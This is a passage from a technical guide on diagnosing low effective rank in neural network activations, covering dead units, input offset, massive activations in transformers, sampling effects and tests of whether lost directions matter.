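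Suppose a layer has 512 ReLU units, 400 of them dead, and an entropy effective rank of 90 on squared, centred values. That rank is only 18% of the width but 80% of the 112 live units, so the live units are still fairly independent. Unit death explains most of the loss because it lowers the maximum possible rank from 512 to 112. Correlation and unequal variance among the live units account for the remaining drop from 112 to 90.

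| Layer | Live units | Entropy effective rank | Divided by width | Divided by live units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most units dead | 112 | 90 | 18% | 80% |
| All units live, many correlated | 512 | 90 | 18% | 18% |
| Healthy earlier checkpoint | 512 | 300 | 59% | 59% |

Effective rank tends to be a larger fraction of the unit count in a small group of units than in a large one, so the rise from 59% to 80% doesn't mean that the surviving units became more independent. By the sampling rule of Chun and colleagues, if a layer of 512 units has a participation ratio of 300, a random sample of 112 of them has a ratio of about 97, or 87% of the sample size. It is fairer to compute the rank of the same 112 surviving units at the earlier checkpoint. If it was already about 90, unit death explains the whole fall.

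### Why the units died

*Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (Norton, 2026) links unit death to the offset of a layer's inputs, which is the length of the average input vector divided by the square root of the total variance. When the offset is large, the inputs are close together compared with their distance from zero. A unit with random weights is then usually either on for every input or off for every input, and a unit that is off for every input is dead from the start.

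Norton trained Atari agents on top of an image encoder with fixed random weights. Most of a Pong screen is a bright, unchanging background, so the encoder's outputs had a median offset of 27.5. Only 3 to 6 of the 64 units in the next layer were live after training. Subtracting the average screen from every input raised the number of live units to between 59 and 63. All the agents trained with this subtraction reached a training score of 18 within 5 million steps, while none of those trained without it reached that score in 50 million.

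The mean's share of the squared total equals offset²/(1 + offset²), so either the share or the offset can be calculated from the other. An offset of 27.5 corresponds to a share of 99.9%. Centring the activation matrix removes the mean from the rank calculation but not from the network, so a spike in the mean that does not lower one layer's centred rank may still kill units in the next layer.

Large training steps are another possible cause. With the Adam optimizer, one step changes each weight by at most about the learning rate, but the changes can add up over a unit's thousands of inputs. In the game Breakout, dividing the layer's learning rate by 49 left 36 to 46 units live instead of 9 to 26, but the agents scored lower, possibly because the smaller rate slowed learning. Norton's evidence comes from small networks and three games, mostly with one run per setting, and changing the offset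 also changed the overall size of the inputs.

### Massive activations and outlier dimensions

In a transformer's residual stream, a few extreme values can determine the effective rank. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one whose magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, they occur in two of the 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break. The largest is about 2,600, compared with a median magnitude of 0.2.

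An outlier dimension, by contrast, is a coordinate with large values at many tokens. The same study found ten in LLaMA2-7B, and none of them contained the massive activations. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) argues that outlier dimensions help models predict frequent tokens.

If the ordinary values in LLaMA2-7B are roughly Gaussian, a single value of 2,600 accounts for about four-fifths of the variance across the 16.8 million values in a sequence of 4,096 tokens. Centring hardly changes this, because averaging 2,600 over 4,096 tokens gives a mean of only 0.6.

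The next table shows the effect on each formula for 512 uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1, when an extreme value is added to one coordinate at one token in every 1,000. All the results use centred data.

| Measure | No extreme value | Value of 1,000 | Value of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 512 | 1.5 | 1.01 |
| Participation ratio | 512 | 2.3 | 1.01 |
| Entropy effective rank, squared values | 512 | 15.6 | 1.07 |
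| Entropy effective rank, unsquared values | 512 | 444 | 92 |
| Threshold effective rank, 99%, unsquared values | 507 | 507 | 504 |

The other 999 tokens in every 1,000 still spread over all 512 dimensions.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a general version for uncentred activations. The largest squared singular value is at least the squared length of the longest token vector. So if the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 999 others, the stable rank is at most 1.1, whatever the other tokens represent.

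They tested the explanation on LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feed-forward block's contribution to the first token. The entropy of the squared singular values then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. The paper's text gives these values in bits, but its plots label the entropy as normalized, so the values can't be reliably converted to effective ranks. In two Pythia models, the massive activations appeared around training step 1,000 of 143,000, so a sudden fall in rank early in training may come from a single token.

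Massive activations mostly affect the middle layers. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) finds that one or two early blocks add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, the two sets of weights in a SwiGLU block respond to nearly the same direction, so multiplying their outputs roughly squares the signal. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that a single input coordinate of one such block controls whether the extreme values appear. Massive activations don't require gating, however, because GPT-2 has them and uses ungated GELU.

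A comparison of activation functions should keep the optimizer fixed, because the optimizer can also affect outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model that did not develop the usual outliers when trained with an optimizer other than Adam.

The choice of tokens may explain some contradictory results. *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports activation values of up to about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where one or two principal components are enough to reach 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. For Llama-3-8B, it reports maximum values of only 30 to 40, and reaching the same share of the variance takes hundreds of components. But Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report very large first-token activations in almost every layer of Llama-3-8B. The two papers may differ in whether their samples include the first token.

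Extreme values show up as large ratios when each token vector's length is divided by the median length, and each coordinate's largest magnitude by its median magnitude. If the effective rank recovers when it is recomputed without the extreme tokens, the ordinary tokens did not lose dimensions. An outlier dimension affects many tokens, so the test for it leaves out the coordinate instead.

Clipping is less reliable because an extreme value inflates the standard deviation that sets the limit. With the value of 10,000 in the table, clipping at three standard deviations raises the participation ratio only from 1.01 to about 2.5. In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) clipped the five highest-variance coordinates of eight language models at the same limit, and the models' order by effective rank did not change, but the largest coordinate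 held only about 9% of the variance on average.

### The spectrum and the sample

Plotting the singular values of both networks on a logarithmic scale, without rescaling them to the same total, shows which part of the spectrum changed. If the largest value grew and the rest stayed the same, the network gained a dominant direction without losing others. If the tail shrank, the weak directions became weaker. If the values drop suddenly to zero after the first N − 1, the sample's N rows are too few.

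Even without such a drop, the check needs repeating on a larger sample. When Chakraborty and colleagues ranked their eight models by participation ratio, the ranking from 10 prompts was unrelated to the ranking from 1,000 (rank correlation 0.05). With 100 prompts, the correlation with the 1,000-prompt ranking was at least 0.98.

### Testing whether the lost directions matter

A drop that survives these checks may still have no effect on what the network can do. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with state-space models, which replace attention with a compressed running memory. The transformers had a much lower entropy effective rank, computed from unsquared singular values, in all but the final layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then replaced each layer's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer.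 When the autoencoders' middle layers were equally wide, the predictions of both kinds of model changed by similar amounts, except at the last layer of the state-space models. Removing the strongest directions also reduced the accuracy of probes for factual relations about equally in both.

Massive activations complicate removal tests. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that setting four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B cut average accuracy on five tasks from 68.95% to 36.75%, but setting them to their usual values left it at 68.94%. The model's accuracy depends on these values as constants, although they contain almost no information about the input. A removal test should therefore leave them in place or replace them with their average over tokens of the same kind.

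To test whether the low-rank network can still learn, researchers can train copies of both networks and a freshly initialized network on new labels for the same number of steps. If the low-rank network learns more slowly than the fresh one, it has lost plasticity. If all three learn equally well, the drop in rank did no measurable harm on that task.

The last step is to reverse the suspected cause in a new training run, for example by lowering the learning rate or subtracting the mean input. If the rank recovers but performance does not, that cause explains only the drop in rank. In Norton's Breakout experiments, subtracting the average screen kept more units live without clearly improving the scores.

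### From symptom to cause

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming check |
|---|---|---|
| Rank rises sharply after centring | Mean spike | The mean has a large share of the squared total |
| Low rank for the width, high rank per live unit | Dead or saturated units | The surviving units had a similar rank earlier |
| Low rank per live unit | Correlated units or unequal scales | Give the live units equal variance: if the rank stays low, they are correlated |
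| Centred stable rank near 1, unsquared entropy rank much higher | Massive activation or outlier dimension | Leave out the extreme tokens, then the coordinate |
| Singular values drop to zero after N − 1 | Too few rows | Add rows |
| Classifier's spectrum drops after one fewer direction than there are classes | Neural collapse | Each class clusters around its mean and accuracy stays high |
| Gap at equal steps but not at equal loss | Different learning speeds | Plot rank against loss |
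| High rank but no fall in loss | Untrained network | Gradients are close to zero |

### What to report

A report on a difference between activation functions needs these details in addition to the measurement settings:

- the learning rates tried for each function and the rule for choosing among them
- the number of seeds, including failed runs, and the rule for identifying failures
- the rank at equal steps and at equal loss or score
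- the number of live units, the test for counting them and the offset of the layer's inputs
- any extreme tokens or coordinates, and the rank with and without them
- the result of at least one test of function.
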